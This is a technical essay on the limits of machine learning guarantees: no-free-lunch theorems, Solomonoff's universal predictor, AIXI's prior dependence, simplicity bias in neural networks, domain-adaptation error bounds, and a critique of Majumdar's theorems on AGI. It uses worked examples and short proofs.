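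*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) argues that real tasks are very unlike this. It measures how patterned data are by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. Short programs are scarce, so patterned data are scarce too. Fewer than one in 10^29 strings of a given length come from a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string.

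Goldblum and colleagues also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If a dataset's labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can predict them much better than chance unless its program is long enough to store a good part of them. A short program that predicts the labels well is therefore strong evidence that they are not random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image and tabular datasets, compressed the networks, and used them to encode the labels. For most of the datasets, the network and the encoded labels together took up far less space than random labels would need.

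Goldblum and colleagues trained a small network designed for images on non-image data, such as records of airline delays, by turning each column of the table into a pixel. The network predicted well even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, and an upper bound on its error, calculated from its training error and compressed size, was close to its actual error. In another test, untrained language models with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would. They conclude that networks and real data share a bias toward simplicity, so a single learner can do well on a wide range of tasks.

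These experiments are good evidence that the uniform average is a poor description of the tasks people actually set. They are weaker evidence about tasks in general, since people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the findings but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why low complexity should be expected. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which any chosen function is short. Past success with simple functions doesn't settle the matter either, because the argument about earlier problems applies to it. (Their own answer is a version of the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs.)

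So Goldblum and colleagues can explain why learning works in a world with shared structure, but they can't prove that the next task will share that structure. Wolpert's mathematics is compatible with their explanation. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for a learner's expected performance, which depends on how well the learner is aligned with the real distribution of tasks. The formula uses two lists of numbers, one describing the learner and the other giving the probability of each possible function given the training data. Each list has an entry for every possible function. If the loss treats all errors alike, the learner generalizes well to the extent that the two lists match.

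### Failure without averaging

Wolpert thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claims that real tasks favour their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify the uniform weighting, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over all possible learning situations would mean. They prefer a weaker theorem that needs no weighting: for every learner that uses only data, there is a task on which it does badly and another learner does well.

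The proof still uses an average, but only to show that some particular task is hard for the learner. Suppose that each input has a label of 0 or 1, all inputs are equally likely, and the learner sees examples of at most half of them. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average error rate over all inputs is at least 1/4. Since an average can't exceed all of the numbers that go into it, the expected error must be 1/4 or more on at least one labelling. A second learner that always outputs this labelling would make no errors on it. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this to show that, on some task that has a perfect rule, the learner has at least a 10% chance of finishing a single training run with an error rate of 10% or more.

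That bad labelling might be a patternless table that nobody would care about, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any given prediction program also fails on some task that does have a pattern. The task is to predict a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. The sequence is still regular, since a second program can generate it by running the first and reversing each prediction. Putnam concluded that there can be no cleverest learning machine, because for any machine one can build another that learns everything the first one learns and one more sequence.

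Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, also compares how many sequences a method can and cannot learn. A method learns a sequence if, after some point, all its predictions are right. Its predictions then give the rest of the sequence, so for any given method, the finite opening up to that point determines the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite openings, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a method can learn only countably many sequences. Because there are uncountably many infinite sequences, too many to number in this way, every method fails on uncountably many of them.

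Neither result depends on equal weights, so the reply that the real world has structure doesn't refute them. It does make them less worrying, because hardly any of the sequences Belot counts could come from a short program, and producing Putnam's sequence requires an opponent with a copy of the learner.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that some learning methods can be better justified than others, even though every learner fails on at least one task. They point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. The user's assumptions go into the model, so the method can be judged by how well it does with the model it is given.

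Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. It draws up a list of a million candidate rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 past patients. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. If F is the set of rules and n the number of examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

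For the hospital, this comes to about 2.6 percentage points. The bound holds for every distribution of patients, provided that past and future patients are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the hospital instead picks the rule with the most mistakes, then by the same mathematics it ends up within about 2.6 points of the worst rule on the list. Given the list, the first method is clearly better than the second.

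The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's result because it only concerns the distance from the best rule on the list, and the best rule may be useless. If missed appointments were as random as coin flips, every rule would be wrong about half the time, and it would make no difference which method the hospital used. Any reason to trust the prediction has to include a reason to trust the list, and if that reason comes from earlier observations, Hume's question comes up again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and think that machine learning still faces the ordinary problem of induction but that the theorems don't make it any worse.

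Their defence applies less well to a language model. Its set of candidate rules contains every function the network can compute, far too many for a bound like this to be useful. Much of the inductive bias comes from how gradient descent selects among the networks that fit the data. Nobody wrote this bias down as an assumption, so nobody can check whether it suits the task, the way the hospital can check its list.

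### Eventual success without a deadline

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains that a guarantee like the hospital's is possible exactly when the set of rules has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Labelling 20 cases in every way takes 2^20 rules, slightly more than a million, so the hospital's list has a VC dimension of at most 19. With a finite VC dimension, some sample size is large enough for every distribution. No such sample size exists when the dimension is infinite, as it is for the set of all functions on the number line.

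If a learner doesn't have to succeed at a fixed sample size, it can be universally consistent, meaning that for every distribution, its expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the examples accumulate. In 1977, the statistician Charles Stone proved this for a simple method, the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new case by a majority vote among the k most similar examples. According to the theorem as stated in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020), the rule is universally consistent for cases described by a fixed number of measurements, as long as k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of examples.

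For example, k could be the square root of n. With a million examples, the 1,000 nearest ones vote. That is enough to average out most of the noise, and because the voters are only 0.1% of the data, they tend to be close to the new case. As n grows, more examples vote, and they tend to be closer. The rule can fail when a case has infinitely many measurements, according to *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?* (2011), though other methods are universally consistent in many infinite-dimensional spaces.

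Stone's theorem is compatible with the counting argument because in the theorem the distribution is fixed before the number of examples grows, whereas in the counting argument the number of examples is fixed before a bad task is chosen. If a learner gets n examples from a line divided into 2n equal stripes, each coloured black or white by a coin flip, the examples land in at most half of the stripes, so for some colouring the expected error is at least 1/4, as before. With enough further examples, a universally consistent learner will predict the colours of these stripes accurately, but narrower stripes would make it fail at the larger sample size.

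*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) cites a stronger result from Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996). If any function is allowed, every learner will improve more slowly than any given rate on some distribution, however slow that rate is. So universal consistency doesn't establish how many examples are enough. A language model trains on a finite text, so a guarantee about the limit doesn't bound its error, even on new text from the same source.

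### People and other learners

The counting argument also applies to people. Someone who sees the three values and answers "0" is right in one nineteenth of the tables that fit. People also draw on schooling and evolution, but these are experience of earlier problems, which the second counting argument covers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the formal theorems concern fixed rules that lead from data to conclusions, and human judgement may not work that way. The result for the table still holds, because any answer given without further information about row 0 has the same chance of being right, even if it came from intuition.

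Reinforcement learning has the same limit. Suppose a learner can guess numbers for input 0 and gets a reward when it guesses correctly. It will find the answer in at most 18 tries. But by then it has seen the row for input 0, and the reward carries no information about the row for input 1. If the table was filled by rolling dice, the learner has to try every row separately. Feedback can be extremely useful because it supplies information that a fixed text may lack, but a learner still needs an inductive bias to generalize beyond the cases where it got feedback.

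If "every regime" means every logically possible task, then prediction alone cannot be reliable in every regime. The same is true of reinforcement learning, human education and any combination of them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer another kind of training to prediction. A critic would have to show that the other kind supplies information that prediction lacks, or that its inductive bias better suits the tasks at hand. Counting functions can't establish either, because it treats all tasks and all learners alike.

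## How far a universal predictor can go

The case for prediction is much stronger if "universal" covers only patterns that some program could generate, which excludes the tables filled by dice in the previous section. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, described a single predictor that does almost as well as every program, whatever the data.

### Mixing predictors

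Suppose 1,024 forecasters have each written down whether every future day will be wet or dry, and exactly one of them is right every day. A newcomer who doesn't know which one can drop each forecaster at their first mistake. Each day, the newcomer's probability of "wet" is the share of the remaining forecasters who wrote "wet".

The newcomer's daily loss, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit. The newcomer loses one bit on a day when half of the remaining forecasters are wrong, and ten such days leave only the perfect forecaster. If 1,023 forecasters fail on the same day, the whole loss comes at once. Either way, the newcomer loses 10 bits in total and nothing afterwards.

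In the general version, experts may give probabilities and start with unequal weights. Let ν_i(x) be the probability that expert i gives to a whole sequence x, and let w_i be the expert's starting weight, where the weights sum to at most one.

1. The mixture gives x the weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, ξ(x) = Σ w_j ν_j(x).
2. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x).
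3. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the expert's. The mixture's extra loss, or regret, is therefore at most log₂(1/w_i) bits relative to any expert i. To predict one symbol at a time, the mixture takes a weighted average of the experts' predictions, where each expert's weight is w_i times the probability it gave to the symbols so far. The derivation assumes nothing about where x comes from, so the bound holds even if the symbols follow no fixed distribution or an opponent chooses them.

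Even if an expert starts with a weight of only 2^−100, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that expert in total, or 0.0001 bits per symbol over a million symbols. But the bound doesn't restrict when the loss occurs. It allows ten confident errors anywhere in the million symbols, each adding 10 bits of loss because the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of only 1/1,024.

### Every program as an expert

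Solomonoff's pool of experts contains every program that a fixed general-purpose computer can run. If no program is the beginning of another, a program of n bits can have a weight of 2^−n, and the weights add up to at most one. Equivalently, the universal predictor's probability for x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x when coin flips supply the program. A short program is more likely to come up than a long one, so it counts for more.

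The regret against any program is then at most about the program's length. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π. The universal predictor's total loss on those digits is at most about 1,000 bits, however many it predicts. It loses more than one bit each time it favours the wrong digit, so it makes fewer than about 1,000 such mistakes and is right on every digit after the last one.

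Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a matching result for random data. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions of a mixture over all such distributions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because no program can be expected to achieve a loss below one bit per symbol on fair coin flips, and the mixture can only do about as well as the distributions it combines.

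The guarantee covers only the total loss, and it holds only if the learner sees each outcome before predicting the next.

Suppose a sensor reports every second whether a safety valve is closed. It has reported "closed" for about a million seconds and will report "open" in the next one. A program that prints "closed" forever is about 20 bits shorter than one that also states when the valve opens, because it takes about 20 bits to pick out one second in a million. The universal predictor therefore gives "open" a probability of about one in a million. The resulting loss of about 20 bits hardly changes the average over the million seconds, even though this may be the only prediction that anyone needed.

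If nobody reveals the outcomes, the weights stop changing and the predictor stops improving. Deployed language models often work this way. For example, a model may answer a question about a tax ruling and receive no feedback on whether the answer was right.

### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another with a translator, so changing the language changes program lengths by at most the length of the translator. The predictor's total loss therefore changes by at most about that many bits.

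Sterkenburg replies that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For any finite sequence, one can design a language whose predictor gives that sequence almost any probability. The inductive bias that the predictor was supposed to supply then comes from the choice of language. He also doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success. The proof of that success needs only that every expert has a positive weight, and any set of weights can be read as a preference for simplicity in some language.

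In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed a way to settle the choice. They measure the length of programs on a computer that can also read everything the observer already has, which they call the observer's information vantage point. For an AI system with a command line and an internet connection, this includes the installed software, the stored files and the web. Such a system can fetch the full text of *Hamlet* with a short download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". If the observer has a better programming language, that language is also part of the vantage point, so a short program can call it.

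More data doesn't always make more information accessible. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. It contains next year's news, but the directions to the right book would be as long as the book itself.

Let q stand for the vantage point and p for the code of a rival predictor. The information that p holds about the data x is the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on x if it could read p as well as q. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

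$$\text{loss}(\text{universal with } q) - \text{loss}(\text{rival } p) \;\le\; \text{information in } p \text{ about } x, \text{ beyond } q \;+\; c$$

where c depends only on the underlying computer. The proof is short. A universal predictor that could read p could run it, and would do at least as well as the rival, apart from the constant. So the rival's lead can't exceed what the universal predictor would gain from reading p.

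For some rivals, this bound is much tighter than one based on program length. Suppose a rival's code contains eight billion random bits that have nothing to do with the data. A bound based on its length would allow eight billion bits of regret, which is too loose to be useful. The new bound doesn't count the random bits because they hold no information about x.

A rival predictor whose code contains next year's football results would predict those results far better than the universal predictor. But nobody can write that code this year except by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program can't reliably create information about the data, even if it uses random numbers. Their bound implies that the chance of a program creating k bits more information about the data than its length plus a constant is at most 2^−k.

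The vantage point addresses part of Sterkenburg's objection. It gives an observer a reason to use one language over another, and removes the worry that someone else's accessible method will turn out far better. But the bias remains. Two observers with different information can make different predictions, and the theorem doesn't show that either will predict reliably. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and claim only that no realistic alternative is substantially better.

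Sterkenburg gives a different reason to prefer simple rules, which doesn't assume that the truth is simple. If the set of candidate rules is simple enough, a rule's error on past cases is a good guide to its error on new ones, so a learner who picked a bad set will probably notice. This argument assumes that past and future cases come from the same distribution, which the universal predictor doesn't require.

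### No computable predictor is universal

Nobody can run the universal predictor, because computing its probabilities requires knowing which programs will eventually print another symbol and which will run forever without printing one. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this in general.

Cleverer engineering can't get around the problem, because Hilary Putnam's argument in the previous section shows that no computable method can eventually pick up every computable pattern, and Putnam wanted a universal method to do both. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2. The predictor loses at least a million bits on the first million symbols, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing. So no constant limits a computable predictor's regret against every program.

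Ebtekar and colleagues note that the program generating the bad sequence takes about as long to run as the predictor. A developer could add that program to the pool of experts, but the enlarged mixture would be a new computable predictor with its own bad sequence. The universal predictor avoids this problem because a sequence built against it in this way is not computable, so no program in the pool generates it.

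Solomonoff's theory, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous, comes close to being computable. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those whose output begins with x. The total can only rise towards the true value. But predicting the next symbol requires dividing one such total by another, and the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg gives a proof that the predictions can't be approximated from below as the totals can:

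1. Suppose they could be. Feed the predictor a run of 1s until the rising approximation shows that it gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, since an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern.
2. Put a 0 there instead, then start another run of 1s and repeat.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor keeps expecting a 1 just before each 0, so it never settles on the right predictions. This contradicts its guarantee.

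Computation can still approach the right predictions in the limit, but nobody can tell how close it has come. Anyone using the method must eventually stop and give a probability. If the stopping rule is computable, so is the whole method, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the original attractive. He adds that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of language and limits, so we learn very little from the label alone.

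### From predicting to acting

The regret bound compares two predictors on the same sequence. It holds even if the sequence reacts to the predictions, but when actions change the data, it doesn't show how well other actions would have turned out. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much difference this makes.

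They studied AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which predicts with a universal mixture over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The following construction can make AIXI obey almost any rule:

1. Pick a computable rule for acting, such as "always press the left button".
2. Define a punishing environment. It behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the rule, but after the first deviation it pays zero reward for ever.
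3. Give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/200. The result is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight.
4. While the agent obeys, both parts make the same predictions, so the evidence never favours one over the other. The odds stay at 100 to 1.
5. Deviating can then be worth at most 1/101, so the agent obeys for as long as it expects the rule to earn more than 0.01.

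For pure prediction, this mixture is almost as good as the original. It keeps 1/200 of every weight, so its total loss is at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, higher. For an agent, the same change can greatly and permanently reduce reward. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong starting weights, it can stick to a rule that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

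So AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what the right button would have done. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats this as a known failure of AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's weights are contrived and come from languages they call unnatural. The trap also disappears in the prediction task if the agent cares only about its next reward, since the threat of later punishment can't influence it. A more general fix is to make the agent explore, but the exploring agent they discuss has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

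### Evidence from neural networks

An ideal predictor that nobody can run would still be informative about language models if they roughly approximate it. An experiment on untrained networks gives one reason to think they do. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. As Sterkenburg describes it, they set the weights at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K measures how poorly a standard method compresses it, so simple functions were far more common than complex ones. Changing how they drew the random weights made little difference.

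Sterkenburg finds the experiment interesting but objects to treating it as evidence of a universal bias. It links one type of network to one type of compression, and the useful question is which data suit that network's bias. Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a proof that wide networks with random weights disproportionately compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They concede that a narrow network isn't quite a short program and that nobody has shown the bias extends to all short programs.

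A result from November 2026 links trained networks to program length more directly. Developers often use weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer over and over, so that they can run any program, and whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. The smallest total weight size with which such a network can compute the function, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight, grows like

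$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can specify a network by listing the positions of its nonzero weights, which takes about log₂ K bits for each. In the other direction, the pattern of zero and nonzero weights stores the program, at about the same number of bits per nonzero weight. If the formula were exact at K = 1,000,000, about 50,000 nonzero weights would be enough.

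With the right amount of weight decay, the best possible network therefore compresses its training data about as well as the best short program, once the tasks are complex enough. But Musat's theorem is about the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Musat's preliminary results also suggest that random weights don't reproduce Solomonoff's weighting in very large networks of this kind. Depending on how the weights are drawn, either almost none of the networks have small weights, or almost none ever output anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a sensible weighting of programs.

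Training data can also push a network towards universal prediction. A network minimizes next-token loss by reproducing its training distribution, so if the training sequences come from random programs, the ideal network is a version of Solomonoff's predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such sequences, with a limit on how long each program could run. They report that networks can learn general prediction strategies from this data and apply them to new sequences through in-context learning.

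Ebtekar and colleagues point out a gap in this evidence. Fitting the training sequences, no matter how they were generated, doesn't determine what the network does on sequences it hasn't seen. If it does well on those, its success must be partly due to an inductive bias it had before training.

A trained network also only approximates the mixture, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the resulting error. If the network's expected loss on a whole training sequence is η bits above the minimum, its extra squared prediction error is at most about η, averaged over environments in the proportions used for training. But, as with the rare regimes discussed earlier, the extra error in a single environment with weight w can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. The exact mixture has only the log(1/w) term, which is far smaller.

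An example of their worst case is a network that guesses at random for the 1,000 symbols after an opening that occurs in about one in a million training sequences. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, so the average training loss rises by no more than about 0.001 bits. In an environment that always starts with this opening, the network loses more than 1,000 bits, whereas an exact mixture might lose about 20 in total. Li and Teng offer this as an explanation of how models can do well on average but badly in rare settings.

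Approximation also weakens the defence based on the invariance theorem. A translator of c bits adds about c bits to an exact predictor's loss. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound on the average error also multiplies η by up to 4^c, which is about a trillion for a translator of only 20 bits. The true effect may be much smaller, but the theory no longer guarantees that the choice of language matters little.

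Developers can improve the guarantee for a rare family of tasks by increasing its share of the training data. If that share is λ, the approximation error term falls to about η/λ, however rare the family was before. But developers have to identify the family before the model is used on it.

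## When the test distribution differs from the training distribution

Developers can't foresee everything people will ask of a model, so the inputs it receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. Whether it still works depends on what the two distributions have in common. Theorists have mostly studied this question for binary classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes. Language models do much more than that, but the main obstacles appear even in this simpler case.

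### A limit on the error after a shift

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on work email, and an employee uses it at home on personal email. The filter misclassifies 2% of work email, but its error rate on the employee's personal email is unknown because nobody has labelled any of it.

Shai Ben-David and his co-authors proved an upper limit on that error rate. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the version that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give is

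$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here S is the source distribution (work email), T is the target distribution (personal email), and e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the error rates of the filter h on each. The other two terms depend on the set of rules the learner can choose from.

Two rules in the set may disagree about one kind of email more often than about the other. Half the divergence, d/2, is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. If one pair disagrees about 5% of work email and 20% of personal email, and no pair has a larger difference, then d/2 is 0.15.

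The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on work and personal email that any single rule achieves. If the best rule gets 2% of work email and 3% of personal email wrong, λ is 0.05. The filter's error rate at home is then at most 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.22.

The proof compares the filter h with the best single rule, h*:

1. If h is wrong about a personal email, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement about personal email.
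2. By the definition of d, they disagree about personal email at most d/2 more often than about work email.
3. When they disagree about a work email, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).
4. Adding these up gives e_S(h) + d/2 + e_S(h*) + e_T(h*), and the last two terms sum to λ.

The figure of 22% is a ceiling, and the filter may still get only 2% of personal email wrong.

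The company can estimate the divergence without any labels by training a classifier to tell work email from personal email. The sampling error can be large, though. For a set of rules with a VC dimension of 19 and a million emails of each kind, it adds about 0.09 to the limit at 95% confidence. Estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled personal email. If d/2 + λ is 0.2, a related bound in the survey implies that a learner with only about 475 labelled personal emails does best to ignore the work email.

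For a large neural network, the bound is usually useless. A network can easily distinguish recipes from tax rulings, so one of its possible rules answers "no" to every recipe and "yes" to every tax ruling. That rule agrees with "always no" on every recipe and disagrees with it on every tax ruling, so d/2 equals 1 and the limit on the error rate is at least 100%. A network trained on recipes may or may not do well on tax rulings, but we can't use this bound to predict which.

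Another bound multiplies the training distribution's error rate instead of adding to it. If every input has the same correct answer in training and in use, and no input is more than c times as common in use as in training, then the error rate in use is at most c times the training distribution's error rate. For example, if c is 5, an error rate of 2% can rise to 10%. The earlier limit for rare regimes is a special case with c equal to 1/w, because moving entirely to a regime that makes up a share w of the training text makes its inputs 1/w times as common. If inputs that had zero probability in training appear in use, c is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

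Redko and colleagues also describe a result by Mansour and co-authors that helps explain why broad training data are useful. Suppose a learner has a separate rule for each of several sources, each with an error rate of at most ε on its own source, and the target is some mixture of these sources. Averaging the rules can give the wrong answer half the time, even if each rule is perfect on its own source. But if the learner weights each rule by how likely its source was to produce the input, the combined error rate is at most ε. A model that recognises which source an input came from and does well on each source can therefore tolerate a change in their proportions, though the result doesn't cover a source that was missing from the mixture.

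### Evidence that fits two opposite answers

The additive bound gives a useful limit on test error if the training and test inputs are similar (a small d) and one rule works well on both (a small λ). Many methods instead assume covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. This assumption fails when the same input has different correct answers in the two settings, as can happen when norms conflict.

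Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift can't replace either of the other two assumptions, similar inputs and a good shared rule. With covariate shift and only one of those assumptions, no learning algorithm can guarantee accurate predictions on the target if it has labelled examples from the source but none from the target.

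Similar inputs are not enough, as the following example shows. An inspector has checked the 500 odd-numbered houses on a street of 1,000 and found no lead pipes, and must predict which of the 500 even-numbered houses have them. The candidate rules all have the form "houses numbered above t have lead pipes, and the others don't".

- The inputs are similar. Two rules of this form disagree about a single stretch of the street, and every stretch has almost as many odd houses as even ones. The rates of disagreement differ by at most one house in 500, so d/2 is no more than 0.002.
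- Covariate shift also holds, because each house either has lead pipes or doesn't, no matter how often the inspector visits it.

The evidence is the same whether none of the even houses has lead pipes or all of them do. If the inspector predicts lead pipes for a share q of the even houses, the error rate is q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so it is at least 50% in one of them. If all the even houses have lead pipes, which the evidence doesn't rule out, no cut-off works for both sides of the street, and λ is close to 1.

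The existence of a rule that is accurate on both streets isn't enough either. Suppose instead that the inspector has checked Oak Street, found no lead pipes, and has to predict for Elm Street. The candidate rules are "neither street has lead pipes" and "only Elm Street has them". If all or none of the houses on Elm Street have lead pipes, one of these rules is right about both streets, so λ is zero, and covariate shift holds as before. But the evidence still fits both rules, and whatever the inspector predicts for Elm Street will be wrong about at least half the houses under one of them. The two rules agree about every house on Oak Street and disagree about every house on Elm Street, so d/2 is 1.

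Researchers have tried to address the problem using unlabelled target data. One method gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where this reweighting helps a great deal in one and does serious harm in the other. Another method trains a network to represent training and target inputs in the same way, so that the divergence disappears. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a case where this succeeds and the source error is low, but the learner still fails on the target. This can happen on the first street, where a description that omits whether a house number is odd or even makes the two sides look alike without changing their pipes.

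Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the domain gets larger. In some of these settings, though, most of the examples can be unlabelled and drawn from the target distribution, and these are usually much easier to get than labelled ones.

The impossibility theorems show that a learner fails in at least one of the cases its evidence allows, but that may not be the actual one. The inspector might guess "no lead pipes" for Elm Street and be right. Knowing that the same builder put up both streets in the same year would also give the inspector a good reason for the guess. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) makes the general point that guarantees on the target distribution are impossible without further assumptions, but well-chosen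 assumptions can make them possible. The example applies equally to a human inspector and a neural network, so it isn't an argument against prediction in particular.

### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar tries to derive a result about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from this dependence on distributions. Under Majumdar's definition, a system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way to score performance and a resource budget. The system must meet nine conditions, such as learning from earlier tasks, benefiting from tools and obeying constraints.

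The proofs about small shifts and finite tests use a condition called breadth. Tasks are scored from 0 to 1, and a system has breadth if it scores at least θ on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system may fail (score below 0.8) on at most 5% of tasks.

Majumdar begins by arguing that generality is relative to the task distribution. If a system does well on one task and badly on another, it can pass under a distribution that always picks the first task and fail under one that always picks the second. The proof is incomplete because some of the nine conditions compare the system with a version that lacks experience or tools, and a high score doesn't show that the system meets them. The underlying observation is correct, but it applies to anyone with uneven abilities.

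#### The worst distribution

Majumdar proves that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average score under any distribution over the tasks equals the score on the worst task. An average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, and a distribution that always picks the worst task reaches that score.

A system that scores at least 0.8 on every task also averages at least 0.8 under every distribution. For such a system, the theorem implies the opposite of Majumdar's conclusion that no distribution-independent notion of AGI can rest on a threshold for the average score. The standard "at least 0.8 on every task" is clear and doesn't depend on a distribution.

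Majumdar accepts that such worst-case standards are well defined, but objects that adding one adversarial task to the set can ruin any system's score. This objection is reasonable for very broad sets of tasks, but it doesn't rule out success on every task in a narrower set. It comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to every learner.

#### Small shifts

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy generality. Given any task that the system fails, we can build a new distribution that picks this task with probability η and otherwise draws from the old distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most η, and the system fails on the new one with probability at least η. If η is greater than δ, the system no longer has breadth.

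The proof therefore works only if the shift is larger than the tolerated failure rate, δ. With δ = 0.05, it covers a shift of 0.06 but not one of 0.01, so it doesn't establish the result for "arbitrarily small" shifts.

An arbitrarily small shift can remove breadth only from a system that is already at the highest failure rate breadth allows. A shift of size s changes the probability of any group of tasks by at most s. A system that fails on 1% of tasks therefore fails on at most 5% after a shift of 0.04, and still has breadth.

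Average performance is similarly stable. A shift of size s lowers the average by at most s, because at worst it moves a share s of the probability from tasks with a score of 1 to tasks with a score of 0. A system that averages 0.90 still averages at least 0.87 after a shift of 0.03, however it was built and whichever tasks become more common.

This guarantee has limited use because real shifts are often very large in total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution has changed but doesn't measure whether the change matters for the task. Going from weather reports to tax rulings is a shift of 1, the maximum. Putting a new date at the top of every request is also a shift of 1, even though it may make no difference to performance.

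#### Robustness, transfer and testing

Robustness, another of the nine conditions, requires that for every allowed change to the tasks, such as rewording them, the system avoids a significant loss of performance with probability at least 1 − δ. Majumdar claims that this fails whenever some change causes a significant loss on any share of tasks above zero. The last step of the proof relies on 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero. If rewording causes a significant loss on 1% of tasks and δ is 0.05, the condition still holds, because the system avoids the loss on 99% of tasks, more than the required 95%.

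A theorem about transfer is sound but says less than Majumdar takes from it. For a system that has adapted to n sample tasks, it bounds the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its true average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where I is the information, in nats, that the adapted system retains about the particular sample. With 10,000 tasks, the gap is at most 0.1 if I is 50 and at most 0.02 if I is 2. So the less a system retains about the sample, the better its measured score reflects its true one. Majumdar draws the reverse conclusion, that measured gains are poor evidence when I is small.

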